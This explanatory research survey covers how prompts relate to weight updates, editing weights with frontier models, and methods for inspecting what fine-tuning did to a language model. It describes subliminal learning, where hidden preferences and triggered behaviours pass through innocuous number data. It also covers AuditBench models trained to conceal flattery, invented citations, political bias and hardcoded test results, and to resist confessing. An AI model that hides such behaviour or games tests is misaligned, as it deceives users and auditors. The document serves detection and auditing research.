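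The heads that Gao and Gao found in the base version of Qwen3-4B kept their role after further training changed the model's weights. They tested the same 189 heads in the instruction-tuned version. With invented labels, those heads alone matched or exceeded the full model's margin. With natural labels, they kept 79% of the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, while random heads kept none. Both parts of the margin were about two and a half times as large as in the base version, at 7.30 nats for the part that follows the demonstrations and 6.75 for the part that follows word meaning, so the balance between them had hardly changed.

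The researchers expected the LoRA adapter that saw longer prompts to develop stronger brakes than the other one. The brakes didn't change in either adapter, but knocking out the reader heads now hurt performance about three times as much. Since all of these models still had demonstrations in their prompts, the tests can't show whether the same methods would reveal a task that training had put into the weights. They do show that an inspector with access to a model's internals can use the activations to trace how training changed the model's use of examples, whichever way the developer adapted it.

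## Whether examples in a prompt act as a weight update

Some researchers argue that examples in a prompt affect a transformer exactly as a change to its weights would. If they are right, prompting and fine-tuning leave the developer with different records, a text or a file of numbers, but the model's computation may be no easier to interpret after prompting than after fine-tuning.

### One gradient step on two examples

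The argument is simplest for a model that only multiplies and adds. Suppose two numbers describe each sentence. The first is 1 for a pleasant experience and −1 for an unpleasant one, and the second is 1 if the sentence mentions food and 0 if it doesn't. Write "foo" as +1 and "bar" as −1, and take two demonstrations:

- a wonderful soup, x₁ = (1, 1), with y₁ = +1
- a broken heating system, x₂ = (−1, 0), with y₂ = −1

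To train on them, start with a linear model that predicts w·x, where w is a pair of weights, both zero. The squared-error loss is L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², and its gradient is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At w = 0 the gradient is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η against it gives

w = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ

With η = 0.5, w is 0.5 × [(1, 1) + (1, 0)] = (1, 0.5). For a dreadful meal, x = (−1, 1), the trained model predicts −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which means "bar".

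Now leave the weights alone and put both demonstrations in a prompt. Linear attention is ordinary attention without the step that turns scores into proportions, so a head's output is simply Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·q), each value multiplied by the match between its key and the query vector. If the keys are xᵢ, the values are ηyᵢ and the query vector is x, the output is

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

The soup scores 0 against the dreadful meal and the heating system scores 1, so the output is again 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5. The two predictions agree for every query because (Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x = Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Training adds up the examples and then multiplies the sum by the query, while attention multiplies each example by the query and then adds up the results.

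von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a more general version that also covers non-zero starting weights. They then trained a single layer of linear attention on thousands of small regression problems, a new one each time. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the ones they had constructed, and the layer behaved like one gradient step even on inputs larger than any in its training. Deeper models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step described them well. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for data of this kind, a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step.

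Ridge regression is another candidate besides gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that Akyürek and colleagues (2022) showed that transformers trained on linear regression can also imitate this method, which *DETAIL* assumes when it scores demonstrations. For the two demonstrations above, ridge regression with a penalty of λ = 1 on large weights gives w = (0.6, 0.2). As λ shrinks towards zero, w approaches the ordinary least squares solution, (1, 0). A gradient step gives food half as much weight as mood, ridge regression with λ = 1 gives it a third as much, and ordinary least squares gives it none because mood alone fits both labels.

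This would be very useful to an inspector if language models worked this way. She can't tell from two examples how far the model will rely on food, but if she knew which algorithm the model was running, she could calculate w once and read the answer from it for every future query.

### The same effect as a change to one layer

Language models use ordinary attention, in which the proportions can't be negative. In the linear version, the soup scores −1 against the damp room, so its "foo" label counts as evidence for "bar". An ordinary head can't subtract a demonstration in this way, so the derivation fails.

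Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, get around this by treating the attention layer as a closed box. Let a be its output for a query with no demonstrations in the prompt, and a + δ its output with them. The MLP that follows begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W. For the MLP to compute the same thing without the demonstrations, the matrix has to change by some ΔW such that

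(W + ΔW) a = W (a + δ)

The smallest change that satisfies this, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, as required, because aᵀa = |a|². ΔW is a single column times a single row, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA update.

A rank-one change to W is not enough in a real transformer, because a skip connection also carries the attention output around the MLP and adds it directly to the residual stream. Changing W does not affect that route, so δ would be missing from it. Dherin and colleagues restore δ by adding it to the MLP's output bias, a fixed vector added to the MLP's result. The full equivalent of a prompt is therefore a rank-one weight change and a bias change in every layer. When they computed and applied both to a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, its outputs without the context matched those with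 it to about a millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to the design of Google's Gemma models, which needs rank-one changes to two matrices and an adjustment to a normalisation scale.

### A different update for every query

Both a and δ depend on the query, and so does ΔW. Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are, and the demonstrations shift the attention output by δ = (0, 1) for each of two queries:

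| | Attention output without demonstrations, a | Equivalent change, ΔW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First query | (2, 0) | rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0) |
| Second query | (0, 1) | rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) |

Applying the first query's ΔW to the second query gives (0, 0), even though the demonstrations had the same effect on both queries. In general, ΔW doesn't change W's output for any vector perpendicular to a.

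An inspector therefore has no single update to read. She would have to calculate a new one for each query and for each further token the model writes. Each calculation requires running the model with and without the demonstrations and recording a and δ, and ΔW adds no information beyond those activations and W. The model itself never computes ΔW, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, likewise describe a transformer's stored keys and values as a weight change whose step sizes depend on the query.

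A fixed approximation is possible. Dherin and colleagues calculated the exact change for up to 100 sample queries and fitted one matrix to all of them by least squares. The matrix's error on new queries fell as the sample grew. They tested this on a single-layer transformer doing regression, where a context has a simpler effect than twelve labelled sentences have in a language model.

The identity is also too general to show that any learning takes place. It holds for any prompt, for layers other than attention, and for an untrained model with random weights. Dherin and colleagues describe the effect of successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be described this way if the loss is chosen to fit. Their better evidence is an experiment, also on regression problems, in which the implicit updates and ordinary fine-tuning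 of the MLP reduced the error at similar rates and changed the weights in similar directions.

### Whether language models learn from prompts by gradient descent

Dai and colleagues (2023) made the stronger claim that language models trained on ordinary text learn from demonstrations in a prompt much as they would from fine-tuning on them. They supported this by measuring how similarly the two methods changed a model's activations.

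Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the measurements on a model with 1.3 billion weights and used the same model before training as a control. An untrained model can't learn from a prompt, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. When they compared changes in attention outputs, the untrained model matched or beat the trained one on four of five datasets, and all the scores were low, between 0.04 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is identical. They also found that the original way of normalising the outputs could give two random changes a score of 0.25. The comparison of attention patterns was less damaging to Dai and colleagues, since the trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets, once by a wide margin.

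They also point out that information flows differently in the two processes. When a model reads a prompt, each layer's computation depends only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on the gradient, which comes back through all the layers after it. A version of gradient descent that trains each layer without using later ones resembled in-context learning more closely, but average similarity rose only from 0.10 to 0.17 on one measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the other.

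Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to drawing conclusions about language models from the regression results. Those experiments show that suitable weights exist and that training on regression prompts can find them, but language models train on ordinary text. At the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would also need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. Results differ even among the regression experiments. By Shen and colleagues' account, Akyürek and colleagues found gradient descent only in small models and something closer to least squares in larger ones.

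Their simplest argument against gradient descent as the mechanism is that shuffling the demonstrations in a prompt often changes the answer, whereas shuffling a batch of examples doesn't change a gradient step, because the step adds up their gradients. Some forms of gradient descent take the examples one at a time and do depend on order, but in LLaMA-7B they depended on it much less than in-context learning did. The argument doesn't affect the rank-one identity, which gives a different ΔW for each order.

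Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same one to eight examples they put in its prompt, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. The predictions from fine-tuning and prompting agreed less with each other than those from two orderings of the same prompt. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models fine-tuned with different settings also agreed little with one another. Training 200 times over on a handful of examples gives erratic results, so fine-tuning and prompting could disagree even if the prompt did act as a weight update.

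The circuit that Gao and Gao describe for short labelled sentences looks up the labels that match the query. They found no step in it that resembles fitting a rule or taking a gradient step. To check that a lookup is enough, they set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand so that it did only the lookup, and it favored the right labels without any training.

In the linear case, a lookup and a gradient step are the same calculation. The expression η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) is a lookup because it compares the query with each stored example and sums the labels, weighted by the match. It is also the prediction after one gradient step from zero weights. The two descriptions stop being equivalent only when a method accounts for how the examples relate to one another. Ridge regression does this when it reduces the weight on food because mood already explains the labels, which a plain lookup can't do.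 The lookup is the more useful description of the circuit for an inspector because its steps correspond to heads and token positions that she can patch.

### Writing a prompt into the weights

A developer can also turn a prompt into a real weight change that stays the same for every query. The established method is context distillation. One copy of the model receives the demonstrations and the query, while a second copy receives only the query. Training adjusts the second copy to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, until it answers as if the demonstrations were in its prompt. The new weights are as hard to interpret as those from any other fine-tuning.

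Takehi and colleagues (2026) reported a method they call weight-space programming, in which a frontier language model examines another network's weights through a programming tool and edits them directly, without gradient descent. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used this method to study what edits the model makes when it has to put a prompt's effect into the weights.

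Skianis and Likas used Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra as editors. The model they edited was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million weights. Each editor received sixteen worked examples of a task and had to make the small model do the task with no examples in its prompt. The editor could run the small model at most fifty times, on up to 64 prompts each time. The instructions did not mention in-context learning or task vectors. The six tasks were giving antonyms, naming capital cities, forming past tenses, translating English to French, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. Skianis and Likas drew three sets of examples for each task and tested the edited model on words and numbers that were not in those sets.

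The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over the runs that finished. The second results column is for a question-and-answer layout that was not used to train or prepare any method.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy in the new layout | Weights changed (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sixteen examples in the prompt | 89.3 | 89.1 | none |
| Edit by Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 13.4 | 8,512 |
| Edit by Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 31.1 | 4.4 million |
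| Edit by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0 | 16.0 | 374,080 |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 12.8 | 545,664 |
| LoRA | 87.9 | 59.6 | 22 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.5 | 56.0 | 494 million |
| Context distillation | 88.0 | 61.9 | 494 million |
| Implicit rank-one update | 12.8 | 13.5 | 8.7 million |

Without examples or edits, the small model scored 0.3%. The editors' lead over fine-tuning is not reliable, since none of the differences remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Leaving out unfinished runs also raises some editors' scores. With every run counted, Opus 5.5 drops to 80.5% and Gemini to 87.6%.

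The editors also used more than the sixteen examples. They could already produce antonyms, for instance, and in about half the runs examined they added their own pairs, which for some tasks included up to 98% of the hidden test inputs. When Skianis and Likas forbade this, Gemini scored 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, against 86.5% to 88.2% for gradient-based methods. Fable 5.1, tested this way on only one set of examples, scored 79.5%. In another test, they gave Gemini only the sixteen inputs, without answers, and a sentence describing the task. The runs that finished reached 94%, so an edit can contain much that the examples didn't supply. An inspector who had kept the sixteen examples would not have a full record of what went into the weights.

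For the implicit rank-one update, Skianis and Likas tried to use the formula of Dherin and colleagues as a fixed edit. It scored 59% on capitals, about 10% on antonyms and past tenses, and zero on the other three tasks. These scores don't contradict the identity, which holds exactly only for one query at a time. Skianis and Likas averaged the update over sixteen queries and applied it to one layer's gate and up matrices, the two that first process the MLP's input, without the bias changes that the skip connection requires. They say a better implementation might do more. Still, the result shows that a change that exactly reproduces a prompt's effect on each query can be nearly useless when averaged into a single edit.

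### What the editors wrote

Most editors instead measured how the sixteen examples shift the residual stream at the end of the prompt, which gives the task vector, and wrote that vector into the weights. A language model that classified the editors' explanations labeled this the main strategy in 89 of 138 runs. In 95 runs the editor used the term "task vector" or "function vector" unprompted, so the editors were applying published research they knew.

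The sparsest edits change a few hidden units in an MLP. A hidden unit compares the MLP's input h with one set of weights, its key, and adds another set, its value, to the residual stream when the two match. An editor picks a unit that is normally almost silent, and chooses its new weights so that it adds

silu(α k·h) × (α k·h) × v / (α silu(α))

Here v is the task vector, k is a direction that detects the end of a prompt in the test layout, α is a constant, and silu is a fixed function that is zero at zero. When k·h is 1, everything except v cancels and the unit adds exactly v, while a k·h close to 0 adds almost nothing. Each unit takes three vectors of 896 numbers, and a typical edit of this kind uses four units.

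Skianis and Likas checked the weights directly because the explanations came from the editors. Of 87 finished edits to this model, 32 had the form just described, 17 changed only the values and kept the existing keys, and 38 did something else. For 47 edits of the first two kinds, they then applied only the part that matched the description. In 37 of them, that part alone kept at least 90% of the edit's accuracy, and in 28 of those it was the whole edit. In five others, all by Gemini, a readable unit was present but the accuracy came from the other changes, so an inspector who looked only at that unit would have misidentified the source of the accuracy. With the 38 edits of neither kind included, the readable part was enough in 37 of 85 edits, or 44%.

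A simple script that writes the same kind of unit nearly matched Fable 5.1 on antonyms and beat it on capitals, but averaged 59% because it failed on translation and arithmetic. When the editors saw such failures, they tried another approach. In one run on past tenses, Fable 5.1 found a wording that the small model already answered correctly, then changed the weights so that the test layout had the same effect as that wording.

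Behavior alone would not have revealed any of this. The edited models gave the same answer as the prompted model on 83% to 87% of test items, compared with 81% to 83% for models trained with gradients. Both kinds of model also tended to repeat the prompted model's mistakes about equally often.

### What reading an edit can predict

The keys explain the poor results in the new layout. In the edits where the unit produced the effect, the largest unit had a typical activation of 6.1 on the task it was written for, 4.0 on the five others, and 0.00 on ordinary text. It was detecting the layout of the prompt and hardly distinguished one task from another. By measuring the unit's activation on a few test prompts, an inspector could predict, without knowing the task, that the edit would stop working if someone changed "Input" and "Output" to "Q" and "A". Fable 5.1's edits did fall from 88.5% to 13.4%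 after that change.

Telling the editor about other layouts reduces the problem. When GPT-6 Astra was told that four layouts would count, its average score across them rose from 32% to 78%, though its score in the original layout fell from 93% to 84%. The median edit grew to 8.7 million weights. On five further layouts it had not been told about, it scored only 21%. Gradient training did similarly on those five, at 17% to 30%, while putting the same examples in a prompt, written in each new layout, scored 80%.

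Edits to larger models were often much bigger. On a model with 7 billion weights and a different set of tasks, Gemini's finished edits averaged 89.7%, against 73.0% for LoRA, but one of them changed 7 billion weights. Large edits were also more likely to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which is measured by a rise in perplexity. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, but 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did.

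Even a small edit is only partly readable. Its key shows when the edit acts, but its value is a task vector, and the words that vector favors give only a rough idea of the task. Skianis and Likas could identify the vectors because they had the examples and could measure the same shift in a prompted model. With that comparison, the sparsest edits are easier to explain than a LoRA adapter or the prompt they replace, because a few units account for the whole adaptation. A weight change can therefore be readable if whoever makes it keeps it small and gives each part a function that an inspector can test.

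## What can be read from a fine-tuned model

The simplest hand-written weight edits are readable because a few units produce the entire effect. Ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to be readable, and it changes millions of weights, none with an obvious function. If the developer provides access, an inspector can still learn about the result from the training data, the weight change, and the model's activations before and after training.

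### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which reading the training data does not reveal what a model learns from it, although training data looks like the easiest of these to inspect. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) to tell a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student began to name the owl as its favorite animal much more often, although it never received the system prompt. They called this effect subliminal learning.

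*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the first experiments on open models, with 10,000 number sequences per student, because the originals relied mainly on an OpenAI fine-tuning service that no longer exists. Some of the effects were very large. A Qwen2.5-7B student trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction.

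The numbers contained almost no detectable trace of the teacher's preference. Sequences from a panda-loving teacher peaked at the same numbers as ordinary ones, mostly those with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678. A simple classifier trained to tell the two kinds of sequence apart scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect was also unpredictable. Ministral-8B students showed almost no effect, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on those animals' numbers.

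A student can pick up more than a preference this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. They removed anything to do with counting or spelling and trained a student on the remaining answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which hold more information than the numbers alone, but a person reading either would have no reason to expect French.

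### Recovering the preference from the data

A language model given the numbers in its prompt does little better than a person. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave models number sequences from an owl-loving teacher and a train-loving one, along with both system prompts, and asked which prompt had produced each sequence. When the evidence from 30 sequences was combined, GPT-4.1 scored 0.68 and the model that had written the numbers scored 0.61, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

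Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, set a harder task. They gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of the data and had it propose system prompts over many rounds, with a score for each proposal. In 20 attempts, it never named the animal. One proposal described a strict solver of number puzzles. Both experiments test whether a model can recognize the preference in the data. They don't show whether a model with the sequences in its prompt would start to favor owls itself, the exact counterpart of training the student.

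The information is in the numbers, however, and other methods can extract it. Amram used the base version of the model that had written the numbers. For each sequence x, he computed

log P(x | "the assistant loves owls") − log P(x | "the assistant loves trains")

and added up the results for 30 sequences. The score rose to 0.96. The inspector has to think of owls and trains first, though, and the method did less well, at 0.70, when the alternative was a teacher with no special instruction.

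Hu and colleagues do not need the guess. If a teacher with system prompt s* wrote the data, the original model's expected loss under any prompt s is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its answers under s* and under s. That divergence is smallest when s is s*, so the inspector can look for the prompt that makes the data most probable. Their method, SALVE, first tunes a continuous prompt of 128 vectors on the data, then asks the model to write out its system prompt. It builds the reply one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. On data from teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal.

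So even fine-tuning data that nobody can read may have an equivalent readable prompt. Checking each sentence of the recovered prompt against the data guards against the misleading translations that Khashabi and colleagues found for continuous prompts. But the recovered prompt describes the data, not the student. SALVE named the teacher's preference even in data from which the student had failed to learn it.

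Whether the student learns the teacher's trait depends on details of the training that the data file doesn't contain. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. A student with a rank-32 LoRA adapter mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, not far above the original model's 8.9%. An inspector who tested this student with an empty system prompt would have seen almost normal behavior. The effect was weaker at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning.

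"Artifact" may be too strong a word, since Hu and colleagues also produced the effect by training only the table that turns tokens into vectors, even in models that had shown no sign of it under the usual method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight more fine-tuning tasks and gives a method that can identify the transfer and prevent it without harming task performance.

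Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how the student acquires the preference. The teacher's system prompt shifts its activations in a nearly constant direction. This direction might represent cats, for example, but it also slightly changes the probabilities of many number tokens in a way specific to that model. The student can predict the numbers better by learning the same shift, and it acquires a liking for cats as a result. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. A different model represents cats with a different direction, which explains why students from another model family seldom inherit the preference.

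This also limits what an inspector could learn by tracing an answer back to its training examples. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even if influence functions picked out the right sequences, it would not be clear how they relate to the behavior. The explanation is in the model's activations, which a list of numbers doesn't show.

### Reading the weight change

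If the student has learned one direction, the weight change should be simpler than its size suggests. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one parts, ordered from largest to smallest. Nief and colleagues split the LoRA additions this way and kept only the first part of each. This recovered most of the effect where subliminal learning had occurred and the rank was below 64. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) goes further and identifies the trait the student acquired, using the LoRA update and directions for words computed from the original model, without access to the training data.

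Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe their own weight changes, using a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the original model for each of thousands of topics. A copy might bring basketball into its answers, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. Because they had chosen the topics, they knew the correct description of every weight change.

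They then trained one more LoRA adapter, A, to work with all of these copies. With M as the original model, ΔMᵢ as the weight change for topic yᵢ, and q as the question "What topic were you trained on?", the training minimizes the average over i of

−log p(yᵢ | q; M + ΔMᵢ + A)

Because A is the same for every copy, it has to make each model report what its own ΔMᵢ introduced, rather than store one answer. To inspect a new fine-tuned model, the inspector adds A to it and asks the question.

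Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 weight changes and tested it on 100 others. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 by how close they came to the hidden topic. The adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned models without the adapter and 1.38 for guessing from their answers to twenty ordinary questions. The adapter still scored 4.58 to 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, which was absent from its training data and which an inspector limited to chat would have been very unlikely to find.

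In a second test, they fine-tuned each copy of the model on a hundred invented news stories that expanded on a single headline, and a new adapter reconstructed the headline better than any method that relied on questioning the model. But each adapter was essentially useless on the other's task. An inspector therefore has to know roughly what kind of change to look for, and also needs thousands of labelled examples of it. An adapter trained on rank-one changes did work on higher-rank LoRA changes. With full fine-tuning, it still worked well on Gemma3-4B but less well on Qwen3-4B.

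The answer is also only a model's report, like the written reasoning of a prompted model. The adapter's reports have been much more accurate, because its training rewarded correct reports on known cases. On an unfamiliar kind of weight change, it could still give a fluent but wrong answer, and the inspector couldn't tell from the answer alone. If the answer is basketball, she can try to confirm this by questioning the model, but she still doesn't know which weights are responsible.

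### Comparing activations before and after

The Activation Difference Lens needs no labelled examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed it to find out what a model had been trained on without access to the data. It starts from the activation difference at token position j,

δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)

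where h is the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The method has three steps:

1. Run both models on the openings of 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and compute δⱼ at each of the first five tokens. Average over the texts, separately for each position. This gives five vectors, and most of what was particular to any one text cancels out.
2. Translate each vector into tokens. One way is to put a scaled copy of the vector in place of an activation at the end of a prompt whose pattern calls for repeating a word, then see which words the model finds most probable. This technique is known as Patchscope. A simpler one, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion into token probabilities directly to the vector.
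3. Steer with the vector. While the fine-tuned model answers everyday requests, add a scaled copy to every position, with the largest scale that still gives coherent text.

They tried this on a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, though readers could not find that preference in the training data. The ten most probable tokens read from the activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

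They then tested it on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had trained on documents asserting false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six on keeping a secret word in a guessing game, and one on the cat numbers. The inspector, an agent running on GPT-5, received the tokens and the steered answers but no training data. It could also send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another model graded the inspector's conclusion from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the inspector had found the broad training objective.

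| Agent | Found the broad objective | Graded 4 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the activation results, five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With the activation results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, fifty prompts | 39% | 1% |

The second column of results is a useful check on the first. For the false-fact models, recognizing that the training was about cakes earned a 2, while higher grades required identifying specific claims, such as the wrong oven temperature. So the method usually reveals the subject of the training, but much less often what the model learned about it.

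To find out why the traces are so clear, Minder and colleagues removed them. If P is the projection onto an average difference δ, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with

P h(original) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned)

which undoes the change along δ and leaves everything else alone. In all three models they tested, this made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse. In two of them, it also made predictions of ordinary web text better. (In the third, replacing activations along other directions did about as much damage to ordinary text, so the result there is hard to interpret.) Their explanation is overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, including at the start of a text that has nothing to do with it.

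### How the trace disappears

If narrow data causes the trace, broader data should remove it. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents of false facts and trained new models on the mixtures. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a score above 2 out of 5. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the background level at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models learned more of the false facts and still lost most of the trace.

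A developer could therefore easily hide what a model was fine-tuned on by mixing in general data, and may do so by accident, because this is also a common way to stop a model from forgetting its other skills. The researchers found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat tuning, which covers a wide variety of requests. Models adapted to a broader subject area fell between the narrowly tuned models and the chat models. The 91% figure applies to models trained on one narrow subject and doesn't show how much the method would reveal about a typical commercial assistant.

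The trace left by narrow fine-tuning is strong where it exists, though. In ten further comparisons, the researchers subtracted the base model's activations instead of the chat model's, so the difference also included the effects of chat training, but the agent's grades hardly changed. An inspector with only the public base model to compare against could still find out that the assistant was later trained on false facts about cakes.

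### Putting activation differences into words

A natural language autoencoder leaves the inspector less to interpret than a list of tokens does. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain what the reconstructor needs, and nobody has to label any activations.

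In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) asked whether a verbalizer trained on one model's activations can also describe the difference between two models. They first checked that it can handle arithmetic on activations by subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king", adding the one for "woman", and doing the same for many other analogies. The descriptions named the expected answer, such as "queen", 80% to 87% of the time when the researchers took the activations at the words themselves, and almost never named the subtracted word.

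They then compared four original models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion weights, with copies that had each learned to conceal a word. For most of the copies, the descriptions of the activation difference included the word. The most informative positions were before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. Activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so the inspector doesn't need a clever question, and the fine-tuned model doesn't have to write anything.

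The failures matter as much to an inspector as the successes. The verbalizer's output included "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every copy, including those hiding something else. Gemma-3-12B gave the weakest results of the four models. The autoencoder built for the original model could not reconstruct the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder, which had received a huge amount of further training on code, so an inspector would have to train a new autoencoder.

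It was also worse than simpler methods at identifying a broad tendency. On three models trained to give bad advice, an agent using the descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens, 3.18 for an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), and 1.80 for an agent limited to chat. The descriptions usually opened with remarks about genre and format, such as a blog-style article tone, and the agent mistook these for the main finding.

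Further training on activation differences helped mainly in one of the two models they tried. They rewarded the verbalizer for naming the secret words of six copies and tested it on seven others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the wrong words stayed mostly below 2%. In Gemma-3-12B, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

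### Auditing models that conceal their training

In most of these experiments, the fine-tuned model did not resist inspection. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *AuditBench*, a set of test models built from Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behavior, they trained some models on chat transcripts that showed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to disclose the behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

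An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model sixteen times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It never had the training data. These are some of its average success rates:

| Tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
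| Chat, plus the target's imitations of users, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers with a dictated opening, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Without the helper model that wrote a wide range of prompts for them, they did no better than chat. Steering towards honesty performed worst because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

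The five tools that read the model's internals helped mainly with models that had trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising their average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for the corresponding models trained on transcripts. After the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for both kinds of model. These results don't contradict those of the Activation Difference Lens, because Sheshadri and colleagues applied their internal tools only to the fine-tuned model, without subtracting the original model's activations.

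Models trained on documents are easier to audit partly because the documents describe the behavior. A model that has learned to predict reports about its own flattery can produce more of them when asked to continue plain text. A transcript only shows the flattery, so a model can learn to flatter without predicting a description of it. With the helper model, the text-continuation tool succeeded on 87% of the document-trained models after the weaker training against confession, and on 83% after the stronger. The document-trained models also confessed more readily, even after being trained not to.

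The mix of data may have contributed. Half of the transcripts were general conversations with no hidden behavior, and Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated material weakened the traces they measured. The AuditBench experiments did not separate this effect from that of the format, so how much it contributed is unknown.

The agent did not always draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One of the internal tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a list of features that people can label. When applied to a model that cheated at programming by writing the expected test results into its code, it found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. The same tool was more useful on a model biased against AI regulation, where it raised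 the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8. The agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that needed no internal access.

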